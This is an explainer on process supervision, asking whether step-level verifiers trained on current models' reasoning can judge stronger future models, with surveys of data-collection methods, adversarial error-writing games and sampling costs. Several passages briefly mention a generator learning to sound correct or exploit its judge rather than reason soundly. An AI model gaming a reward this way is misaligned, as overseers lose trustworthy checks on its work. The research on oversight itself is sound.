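# Whether training data drawn from current AI models can prepare process supervision for the reasoning of stronger ones

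## Process supervision and the problem of stronger models

Process supervision trains AI models on the quality of their reasoning as well as on their answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Under process supervision, people or programs mark each step as right or wrong, and developers use the marks to train a second model to check reasoning that nobody has marked.

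The marked steps almost always come from current models. Developers would like the checker to work on later models too, but those may produce mistakes or valid lines of reasoning that no current model produces. It is hard to know whether a checker can handle either, because nobody can test it on a model that does not yet exist.

### Chains of thought, steps and verifiers

A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The phrase first named a prompting technique, but *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the normal output of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. A step is a short piece of that output. In one of the paper's examples, the step begins a proof by contradiction by supposing that √2 equals a fraction a/b.

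Formatting mostly determines where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, split the text at blank lines. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, object that such rules impose an artificial structure. Code, for instance, is nested, and a badly placed cut can make a correct but unfinished step look wrong.

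The generator is the model that writes the solutions. The verifier is a model or program that judges whether a solution, or a step in it, is correct. Balcan and colleagues define a verifier as a function that takes a problem and the steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the latest step follows legitimately from what comes before it. To check a whole solution, one runs the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first "no" marks the first error. The definition doesn't restrict the verifier's output after that point, because it covers only steps whose predecessors are correct. The verifier also checks only validity, so a solution made up of true but useless statements passes every check.

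### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision labels a solution by its final answer alone, while process supervision labels its steps. If a model makes two sign errors that cancel out, outcome supervision therefore labels the solution correct despite the wrong steps. To account for such cases, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used two measures in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first comprehensive comparison of the methods. They measured the rate of wrong final answers and the trace error rate, which is the share of problems with correct final answers whose working contained at least one wrong step. They included the second measure because checking only the final answer would miss these errors.

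Outcome labels also don't show where a wrong solution failed, so the verifier has to learn to locate errors from many examples. A step label identifies the location, but it costs more because someone has to read the working. Lightman and colleagues hired people to mark each step as positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral, and for most of the project the labeller stopped at the first negative step. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution.

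Some interest has since moved from scoring steps to rule-based checks of final answers, a shift that *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* associates with the "DeepSeek-R1 era" (2025). Those checks work only on problems whose answers a program can recognise. Lightman and colleagues expected that more complex domains would often lack such answers, and long proofs and research plans do lack them. Step-level checking matters most for this kind of work, which people also hope to give to stronger models.

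### From step scores to a solution score

A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier trained to score each step of a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the score as *q*ₜ, the estimated probability that step *z*ₜ is correct given the problem *x* and the steps *z*₁ to *z*ₜ. An outcome reward model instead learns from final answers and gives the whole solution one score.

People often use a PRM to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem, and for that they need a single number per solution. Lightman and colleagues define it as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it by multiplying the step scores:

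solution score = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₜ, where *t* is now the last step.

By the chain rule of probability, the product of the *q* values is the chance that all the steps are correct. This holds only if each *q* is the chance that its step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct.

If a PRM scores the four steps of a solution at 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98, multiplying them gives the solution a score of about 0.55. A rival with four steps at 0.90 each scores 0.90⁴, or about 0.66, and wins, even though three of the first solution's steps score higher than any of the rival's. One doubtful step can therefore make a solution lose, which is sensible because a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

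Lee and colleagues score a solution by its lowest step score instead of the product. In the example above, this gives 0.60 and 0.90, so the order stays the same. The two rules can rank solutions differently when their lengths differ. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each has a product of about 0.60, below the 0.66 of the higher-ranked solution in the example, but its minimum of 0.95 is above that solution's 0.90. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. This bias could matter for stronger models if they write longer solutions.

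A PRM can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of its score, so the rewards for a whole solution add up to the logarithm of the product above. It also warns that if the PRM gives high scores to steps that merely look plausible, the generator may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

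### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on process supervision for future models runs as follows.

1. Targeted collection draws its examples from current models. (Targeted collection means choosing or provoking particular model outputs for labelling because they should teach the verifier most.)
2. Stronger models will reason in ways absent from those examples.
3. A learned verifier is reliable only on reasoning like its examples.

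Therefore process supervision cannot anticipate stronger models.

Premise 1 describes normal practice. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 step labels, from solutions written by a single fixed generator. In selecting solutions, they favoured wrong ones that their current PRM rated highly. No selection method can return a solution that the generator never writes. Such a collection is generator-bounded, meaning that it is limited to examples that current generators can be made to produce at an affordable cost. The premise is open to attack on cost, because a language model gives some probability, often a minute one, to almost any text. A stronger model's solution might therefore turn up if one sampled a weaker model often enough. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which is how much probability the weaker model gives to the outputs that the stronger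 one would produce.

In support of premise 2, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expect superhuman models to show "complex and creative behaviors" that people cannot fully understand. A milder version of this has already happened. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes the thinking of recent reasoning models as full of branches, self-corrections and redundant passages, unlike the tidier final responses. But reasoning can be new in its wording, its overall plan or its individual inferences, and each affects a step-by-step verifier differently. A proof with a surprising plan may consist entirely of textbook steps. The argument therefore works only if the steps themselves are unfamiliar, or if the plan confuses a verifier that reads each step in context. Stronger models might produce unfamiliar steps simply by leaving more out, compressing several steps into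 one line.

Premise 3 has some theoretical support. Balcan and colleagues' simplest guarantee covers only solutions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, so it no longer applies if a generator keeps rewriting a rejected step until something passes. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) suggests that problems could also arise in practice because a reward model built on a weak model's data "might only understand the behavior of the weak model". The reward model is likely to give a low score to a step from which the weak model failed to reach the right answer, even though a stronger model might have finished from there without difficulty.

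Still, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that process supervision will fail. A PRM usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics before any labelled steps, and some of what it learned may carry over. Premise 3 depends almost entirely on the words "only" and "like". If a verifier can learn what makes an inference valid, new inferences are like the old ones in the way that matters, but if it has instead learned what its generator's mistakes tend to look like, the resemblance is only superficial.

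A weaker and probably more useful conclusion is that the verifier gets less reliable as generators improve, by an amount that someone would have to measure. Developers could respond by labelling fresh solutions whenever a new model arrives, and Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of continual updating. But the verifier would still trail the generator, and developers would need people who can label the new solutions. Their survey also warns that once models surpass their annotators, people will struggle to tell a subtle false step from a correct but novel one. Scalable oversight addresses this problem through methods that help people supervise AI work they could not do or fully check unaided. The three premises concern which solutions the labellers see, so they would stand even if every labeller were infallible.

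### New errors and new strategies

A verifier facing unfamiliar reasoning can pass a wrong step or solution (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) call the first a soundness error and the second a completeness error.

Suppose a verifier is trained on labelled examples whose only errors are arithmetic slips and misremembered formulas, because those are the mistakes current models make. Someone then gives a stronger model an infinite table of numbers, with 1 in every diagonal cell, −1 just to the right of each 1, and 0 everywhere else, and asks for the sum of the row totals. The model writes that adding up the columns first must give the same result, and answers 1. It has added the columns correctly, since the first column adds up to 1 and every other column to 0. But each row adds up to 0, so the right answer is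 0, and the model's error was to swap the order of two infinite sums. The verifier may well falsely accept this step, because its training examples contained no errors of this kind.

False rejection could occur on a hypothetical question about how many matches a knockout tournament with 100 players needs. Every labelled solution counts round by round: 50 matches, then 25, then 12 with one player sitting out, and so on to a total of 99. A stronger model writes that each match removes exactly one player and 99 players must go, so there are 99 matches. This step is valid and shorter, but a verifier whose correct examples all add up rounds may give it a low score because it doesn't resemble them.

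Both failures already occur with current models. Lightman and colleagues give the example of a probability problem in which two people each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. The first passes a ball to the second, who then passes one back. The solution counts five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour, but doesn't account for the second person holding two balls of the colour just received. The PRM accepted this solution, even though it came from the same generator that had supplied its training examples. The opposite failure can occur when a solution corrects itself. Lee and colleagues point out that a verifier that stops at the first mistake often gives no credit to a long solution that later fixes it. A failure on a stronger model's work therefore supports the argument only to the extent that the novelty of the reasoning caused it.

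Balcan and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the system builds on the wrong step, whereas after a false rejection the generator can try again. That holds when another acceptable route exists. If the new strategy is the only one that solves the problem, trying again won't help, and if the verifier's scores serve as rewards, training will push the generator away from that strategy.

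Measuring one failure reveals little about the other. A verifier that rejects everything unfamiliar would catch every new error but also reject every new strategy. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, would look excellent. Evaluations also need to measure the share of correct solutions it accepts, and ideally both rates separately for unfamiliar reasoning.

### Stand-ins for a model that does not exist

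Verifiers can't be tested on the reasoning of models that don't exist yet, so every study uses a stand-in available now that differs from the verifier's training examples roughly as a future model's reasoning might. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar input, harder questions and steps written by a different model. Three of the four common stand-ins change the model that writes the steps, and the fourth changes the question.

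The most direct test is in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trains judges on answers from older, weaker models and tests them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The two groups stand in for today's models and tomorrow's, and the judges choose between two complete answers. This design can't test a leap larger than the gap between existing models, and it doesn't separate the effects of greater strength from those of changes in style.

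A larger model can stand in for a more capable one. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on a weak model's labels, as an analogy for people supervising superhuman systems. The weak model supplies the judgments in this setup, whereas in targeted collection it supplies the solutions. The analogy doesn't capture ability beyond the human record because, as they note, the strong model was already trained on human work at the level it is supposed to reach.

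Some studies follow the same model through more training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) examines critics that must keep judging a generator as reinforcement learning changes it. Such a critic predicts how well an unfinished solution will turn out, not whether its latest step is valid. This design does not test a new base model with new knowledge, and when the judge also provides the reward, some of the change in the generator may come from learning to exploit the judge.

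The last stand-in for a stronger model is a harder problem. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains evaluators on easier problems and applies them to solutions of harder ones. It doesn't use a stronger generator, so the mistakes in the harder solutions may come from a model working beyond its ability. These may differ from the mistakes of a model that can solve such problems easily.

A real successor would change both at once, because people would also give it harder problems. All four designs score the verifier against answers that researchers already have, so they test it only on reasoning that people can still check.

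## How targeted collection finds examples to label

Premise 1, that targeted collection draws its examples from current models, is not literally true of every method, because people and simple programs can also supply examples without a generator. The methods also differ a good deal in how far the labelled text strays from what a generator ordinarily writes. Some only pick among its ordinary solutions, while others search through alternative continuations, train a second model to write mistakes, or keep labelling a generator's work as it improves.

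### Selecting among ordinary solutions

Lightman and colleagues collected about 5% of PRM800K's labels in a first phase, in which the generator proposed several versions of each next step and labellers could write a step themselves if every proposal was wrong. The work was slow, many proposals repeated one another, and solutions often got stuck in reasonable steps that led nowhere. For the rest of the project, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance.

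That second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round the generator wrote many solutions to every problem, the current PRM ranked them, and labellers read the highest-scoring solutions whose final answer was wrong. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer solutions". A wrong answer means at least one step is wrong, and a high score means the PRM has probably missed it, so this method finds likely PRM mistakes before anyone reads the solutions. The PRM then trained on the new labels before the next round. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85% in the first phase. Even so, 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because labellers stopped at the first wrong one.

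Targeted collection identifies wrong solutions by their final answers, so labellers seldom see a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, however convincing it is.

Human labels cost too much for Lightman and colleagues to build PRM800K both with and without selection, so they measured the benefit of selection on smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the selector found most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. By comparing the slopes of the trend lines with and without selection, they estimated that each label was about 2.6 times as useful when solutions were selected this way as when they were chosen at random.

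The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below the trend. The researchers' best explanation was a lack of diversity, because 200 solutions are a fifth of the pool of 1,000. This is only one data point, but it is what we would expect if collection is limited to what the generator produces and labellers have already seen the most useful part of the pool. The researchers also tried retraining the selector as labels came in, as they had done for PRM800K, but training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better.

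The researchers tested these PRMs by having them choose the best of 500 solutions from the same small generator. The 2.6 figure therefore measures how efficiently a verifier can learn one generator's mistakes, but doesn't show whether what it learns also applies to another generator.

Another way to choose examples is to label the solutions on which a verifier's predictions are uncertain. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ActPRM, a process reward model in which many small classifiers share one language model and each estimates the probability that a step is correct. In their best settings, ActPRM flags a step if the average estimate is between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the estimates differ from one another by more than a small threshold. It sends a solution for labelling if it flags any step up to and including the first one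 it predicts to be wrong. For instance, it would flag a step with an average estimate of 0.80, but not one with an average of 0.98 and close agreement among the classifiers.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, labelled solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that also served as the starting point for the PRM. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched training on the full pool with half the labels. The test was ProcessBench, in which the verifier has to find the first wrong step in model-written mathematics solutions. Duan and colleagues then ran the method over more than a million further solutions, kept about 60% of them, and reached an F1 score of 75.0%, the best result at the time for a PRM of its size. The F1 score combines performance on wrong and correct solutions.

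Choosing solutions that classifiers are unsure about is less useful than choosing convincing wrong answers if the aim is to prepare for new kinds of error. All the classifiers might confidently accept the infinite-sum mistake described earlier, and the solution would then never go to a labeller. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, had their verifier judge each solution several times. Experts labelled mainly the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed, plus a small share on which they agreed, to guard against this problem. They produced more than 40,000 annotations of solutions from leading models of the time. Another model first condensed each solution and dropped the false starts, so the experts never saw the original reasoning in full.

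### Searching for the first wrong step

Search goes a little further by making the generator continue from points it might not often reach. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, an algorithm that locates the first wrong step without human labels. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer, cuts it in the middle and has a model finish it several times from there. If any of the new endings is correct, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

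In one example, the algorithm cuts a solution after steps 4, 6 and 7. A quarter of the endings generated from step 4 are correct, as are half of those from step 6, but none from step 7 are, so the algorithm labels step 7 as the first error. Halving the solution each time takes less computation than checking every step. For a 16-step solution with eight endings per cut, it takes about 32 endings instead of 128.

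The algorithm also keeps the endings in a tree and reuses the wrong ones as new solutions to search. It favours wrong endings that start from a point where most other endings succeed, because a mistake there was avoidable, and it also favours shorter endings. Luo and colleagues took the idea of prioritising convincing wrong answers from PRM800K, but they used the generator's success rate instead of the PRM's score. The search produced over 1.5 million step labels. When the resulting PRM was used to weight the votes among sampled answers, the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems held out from the MATH collection.

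Both the steps in the tree and their labels come from a current model, which is a tighter limit than PRM800K had. As already described, a valid step is labeled wrong if the model can't reach the right answer from it, and more search with the same model would not fix this. A false step is also labeled correct if the model recovers from it.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence of the drawbacks of training PRMs on labels of this general kind. The labels for its PRMs came from completing each solution eight times from every step. Even with more data, these PRMs had no noticeable advantage over one trained on PRM800K's human labels and were significantly worse at identifying the wrong step.

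### Training an adversary to write wrong steps

Selection and search find only the mistakes that the generator happens to make. An adversary is a generator trained to write wrong steps that the verifier will accept, so its output can differ greatly from what the original model would ordinarily produce. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One becomes the adversary, called a "sneaky generator". It learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones from pairs in PRM800K, where a correct and an incorrect step follow the same opening. For each pair, GPT-4 chooses one of five common types of error and then explains the change. The other copy becomes the critic, which writes a short analysis of a step and gives a verdict.

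In each round of the game, various existing models write solutions and the adversary rewrites a randomly chosen step to make it wrong. Chen and colleagues test the rewritten step without human review by having the model that wrote the original solution try to finish from both versions. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the rewritten one. The critic then judges the step. If it detects the error, it receives +1 and the adversary −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The adversary is also penalized when a rewritten step fails the test, because it would otherwise have little incentive to write steps that prevent a correct solution.

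This check accepts only errors that ruin the solution for a current model. It excludes false steps that still lead to the right answer and errors from which the model sometimes recovers.

Two rounds of the game raised the critic's average score on ProcessBench from 70.8% to 77.7%. The task was to judge single steps, half of them wrong, so the score is not comparable with ActPRM's. The second round helped only when the improved adversary played the original critic. It won 32.5% of the time, and data from that game produced the final result. Against the improved critic it won 13.2% of the time, and training on that data lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues compare this to chess players, who learn most from opponents of similar strength. Adversarial training thus needs an adversary that keeps up with the verifier, which is hard to arrange when both come from the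 same modest base model.

The results are less encouraging on DeltaBench, the test that bears most directly on stronger models. It contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, whereas the critic trained on shorter solutions. The critic's average score rose from 54.9% to 60.5% because it accepted more of the correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%), but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. So the game made the critic more likely to accept steps in unfamiliar-looking reasoning, whether or not they were correct. This trade may be worthwhile in a search that wastes time on false alarms, but it is disappointing for a game about catching errors.

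*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game, called APRM, in which an adversary alters steps from the reference solutions that come with the MATH problems. The rewards are as follows.

- The verifier earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.
- The adversary earns +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

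The verifier and the adversary take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the verifier's examples are reference steps, and half come from current and earlier versions of the adversary, so that the verifier keeps its ability to detect old tricks. An extra reward for variety discourages the adversary from relying on a single trick. Without this reward, the accuracy of one model guided by the verifier fell from 85.2% to 80.9%.

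An altered step must first stay close to the original. It must be between half and twice as long, be similar in meaning but not too similar, and change at most about a third of the text. These limits keep the adversary from writing nonsense or a wrong step that belongs to a different plan. A program then decides whether the step is wrong by comparing it with the reference through algebra, numerical checks and tests of units.

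Within those limits, the errors did become subtler. One problem concerns a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd faces double, and if it is even, all the even faces halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the adversary miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule and doubled every face. By the end, its only mistake was in how it combined the two cases. It correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 2/9.

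Juneja and colleagues tested the trained verifier, APRM, by having it guide other models through problems one step at a time. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest rival PRM in their comparison, which learns from tree search. They also report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions outside the training distribution. The average gain calculated from the individual scores is smaller than 3.4 points. The table shows APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS in percentage points, calculated from the same scores.

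| Model guided | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The mean of all twenty differences is 2.3 points. The difference on JEEBench is 3.1 points, and the figure of 5.3 is a better match for OlympiadBench. APRM has no lead on MATH500, which resembles its training problems, so the whole gain comes from less familiar problems. This pattern is consistent with the verifier having learned something general from the adversary.

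The discrepancy matters more for another claim in the paper, that PRMs trained on fixed data lose their value as the guided models grow. As evidence, the paper reports that ReST-MCTS fell 7.6 points behind Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, on Gemma-3-27B. But the individual scores put ReST-MCTS ahead on four of the five benchmarks and only 0.9 points behind on the fifth, so no average of them could give a deficit of 7.6. The scores do show that an adversary and a verifier with 8 billion parameters each can help a newer model with 120 billion, but not that ordinary PRMs stop helping.

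APRM repeatedly misses errors in which a solution applies a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, when GPT-OSS-120B had to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√*n*⌋/√*n* converges, where ⌊√*n*⌋ is the square root of *n* rounded down, it used a test that requires the signs to alternate from term to term. The signs in this sum change only when *n* reaches a square number, but APRM accepted the step. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their adversary is poor at generating errors of this type, perhaps because it is too small.

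Their comment on the problem also wrongly describes the series as conditionally convergent. Each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2 in absolute value, so the partial sums oscillate without converging. A better adversary would not fix a mistake in the labels.

They also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither model can do better by changing its behaviour alone, though they don't claim that training finds it. Even at equilibrium, the verifier would do well against this particular adversary, with its size and the limits on its edits, but a stronger generator might make different errors.

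### Labelling the proofs of an improving generator

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) get harder examples by improving the generator. Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It judges the reasoning rather than a final answer, though it doesn't score every step. Experts scored the first set of proofs. The verifier then supplied the reward for training the generator, which learned to write better proofs. Some of the new proofs had flaws that the verifier was likely to miss in a single attempt. These became training examples for the next verifier.

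People labelled the new proofs at first, but this took longer as the errors became subtler. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier examine each proof many times. Whenever it reported a problem, further runs checked whether the problem was real. They call this check meta-verification and consider it easier than finding the problem. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no report of a problem was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

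Running the verifier repeatedly helps catch flaws that it detects only occasionally. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw. The chance that 64 attempts all miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance, all 64 miss it about 94% of the time. When they all miss it, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw. A new kind of error is likely to be this hard to detect.

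Still, experts judged that the loop's final system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. In each round the verifier had to judge the output of a somewhat better generator, so this method comes closest of these to preparing for a successor. But the verifier never had to judge a much stronger generator's output without first being given examples of it.

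Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that labels a model makes for itself can stop improving it. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on their own verdicts about logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. Google's Gemma 3 4B started at 31.0% accuracy and reached 44.8% at best, compared with 53.3% when trained on labels based on the true solutions. The larger 12B model reached 52.8% after several turns of criticism and revision, close to the 53.6% it reached with labels based on the true solutions. These scores measure how well the models solve puzzles, not how well they judge steps, but they suggest that how far a model can improve on its own labels depends on how good its judgment already is.

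*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that rewards a model generates for itself are limited by what the model already tends to do unless an outside check is added. The review also finds that a verifier's errors shift as the generator improves, so its accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy later. DeepSeekMath-V2 began with expert scores as an outside check, but its last two rounds relied on what the verifier had retained from those scores.

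### Examples from people and from rules

Human-written mathematics is the clearest exception to premise 1. *LeanTutor* (2026), a project on automated tutoring, includes 225 correct proofs about the natural numbers that five of its authors worded themselves. The project made 146 wrong proofs from many of these by removing one of the last three lines at random, to imitate students who skip a necessary step. The set therefore required no mistakes from a language model. However, it has only 371 proofs, compared with PRM800K's 75,000 solutions, and the mathematics is elementary.

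Research papers contain more serious mistakes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected. These errors were subtle enough that specialists missed them, and many are probably unlike those in competition solutions. But the authors may have missed other errors or corrected them without saying so. A step with no recorded error may therefore still be wrong, which is a bigger problem in training data than in a benchmark. Such papers are also few, and experts in each field would have to supply the missing labels.

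People can also supply unfamiliar valid reasoning, and this may be the more important contribution. An adversary that corrupts correct steps gives the verifier new errors but no new strategies. Published proofs contain ideas that a current generator would seldom find, so they could help keep the verifier from rejecting valid reasoning. But these proofs skip steps, and someone has to divide them up and check them. Formal proof checkers can do some of this work, although translating formal proofs into ordinary language introduces new mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) obtained 152,005 step labels this way without human annotators. Before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 audited 47 proofs labeled "incorrect" and found no error in 20 of them.

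Programs can also corrupt correct reasoning by rule, which takes far fewer resources. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build a chain of logical deductions from templates and use a symbolic prover to confirm every step. They then corrupt one step, for example by applying a rule backwards and concluding that Tom is a dog because all dogs are mammals and Tom is a mammal. They use the prover to confirm that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and a program rewrites the later steps as if that conclusion were true. Finally, they translate both chains into ordinary language. The method identifies the first error exactly without sampling a generator's reasoning.

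Some of these errors are hard for current models to find. When Chi and Wang asked models to identify the first wrong step in 100 such chains, GPT-5 succeeded on 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 on 82.5%. However, the chains were weak training data for mathematics. Training a Llama model on 20,000 of them raised its F1 score on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, far below the 75.0 that ActPRM reached from a base model specialised in mathematics. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors.

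More variety might not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied multiplication of four-digit numbers and small Sudoku puzzles. They wrote rules to imitate mistakes they had seen models make, then trained three small models to announce and correct the artificial errors. For multiplication, with 10,000 tries per step, the rules reproduced at least 95% of the models' own errors digit for digit.

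The models were still much worse at recognizing natural errors than artificial ones. Gemma 3 1B noticed 83% of the artificial multiplication errors but only 20% of those that a model had made naturally. The Qwen model's drop on multiplication was smaller, from 100% to 78%, but on Sudoku it fell from 94% to 8%. Wu, Kapur and colleagues argue that natural errors depend on their context in a way that random ones don't. A model might get a particular carry wrong because of the digits around it, whereas the rules that generated the artificial errors could put them anywhere.

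In this experiment, the training errors covered nearly all the real ones, yet the models often failed to detect those errors when they arose in their own work. This weakens the argument that targeted collection will prepare a verifier for a stronger model's errors as long as the training set contains them somewhere. However, the models were very small, and a model may be especially poor at detecting a mistake it has just made, so a separate verifier could do better.

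A language model could write more natural errors, but the data then depends on a generator again. For *VersaPRM* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrote correct steps to introduce contradictions, false assumptions and other faults, producing 73,829 wrong steps. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried something similar and found that the model's text often revealed that a mistake was deliberate, or that the mistake was implausible. *LeanPRM* had to filter out proofs that revealed their mistakes in this way. Hand-written rules also depend partly on current models, since people usually write them after looking at what those models get wrong.

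### How far premise 1 holds

Some training data for process supervision does not come from current models. Labellers wrote some of the steps offered during PRM800K's first phase, people have written both proofs and errors that no model produced, and a prover can generate wrong steps from templates. None of these sources yet combines scale, variety and good transfer to ordinary mathematical reasoning. In the large collections that developers use to train process reward models (PRMs), nearly all of the reasoning is limited to what current models can produce, and the labels are increasingly limited in the same way.

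The adversarial methods extend that limit but don't remove it. A model can introduce errors into a solution even if it couldn't solve the problem itself, so a weak adversary with good reference solutions could in principle write some of the errors that a stronger model will make. APRM's results with much larger models are consistent with this, but they measure final answers, which a verifier can improve by catching familiar slips that strong models still make. SPC did examine individual steps from newer reasoning models, and its critic caught fewer errors in them after adversarial training than before.

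A sharper test would withhold one type of error, such as misusing theorems, from the adversary and then check whether the verifier catches that error in a stronger model's work. APRM came close to this test by accident, and the verifier failed in the cases Juneja and colleagues describe. The adversary helps even less with new strategies, because all the correct steps in the game come from existing solutions.

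## Whether a weaker model can be sampled for a stronger model's reasoning

Instead of using an adversary, someone collecting examples for a verifier could sample a current generator until it writes what a stronger model would write. Ordinary sampling would eventually produce this text, because the softmax function, which turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, never gives a token (a word or part of a word) a probability of exactly zero. But *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct solutions are so improbable that sampling at a realistic scale will not produce them.

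Truncated sampling, which many experiments use, is an exception. It drops the least likely tokens at each step, so any text containing a dropped token has a probability of exactly zero. Turning off truncation makes the text possible again, so the limit is how much a collector can sample.

### What a rare solution costs

Let *p* be the probability that one sample contains the reasoning we want, in any wording. The chance that *N* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To keep that chance at or below δ, we need

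*N* ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ ln(1/δ) / *p*,

because −ln(1 − *p*) is close to *p* when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of success, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so *N* is about 3/*p*. The same arithmetic works backwards. If *K* samples contain no success, we can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*K*. After 128 failures, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

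Suppose a strategy has eight key steps, and the model proposes each one with probability 0.1 once it has the earlier ones. It writes the whole strategy with probability 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. A 95% chance of seeing the strategy at least once would take about 300 million solutions, compared with the 75,000 in PRM800K.

The collector needs far fewer samples if a scorer can recognise each right step as it appears. The collector then samples first steps until a right one appears, keeps it, samples second steps from there, and so on. Keeping the chance of failure at each step to 0.05/8, or about 0.6%, is enough for a 95% chance of completing all eight steps. That takes ln(160)/0.1, or about 51 samples per step and about 400 in total. A collector who moves on as soon as each right step appears needs only 80 samples on average.

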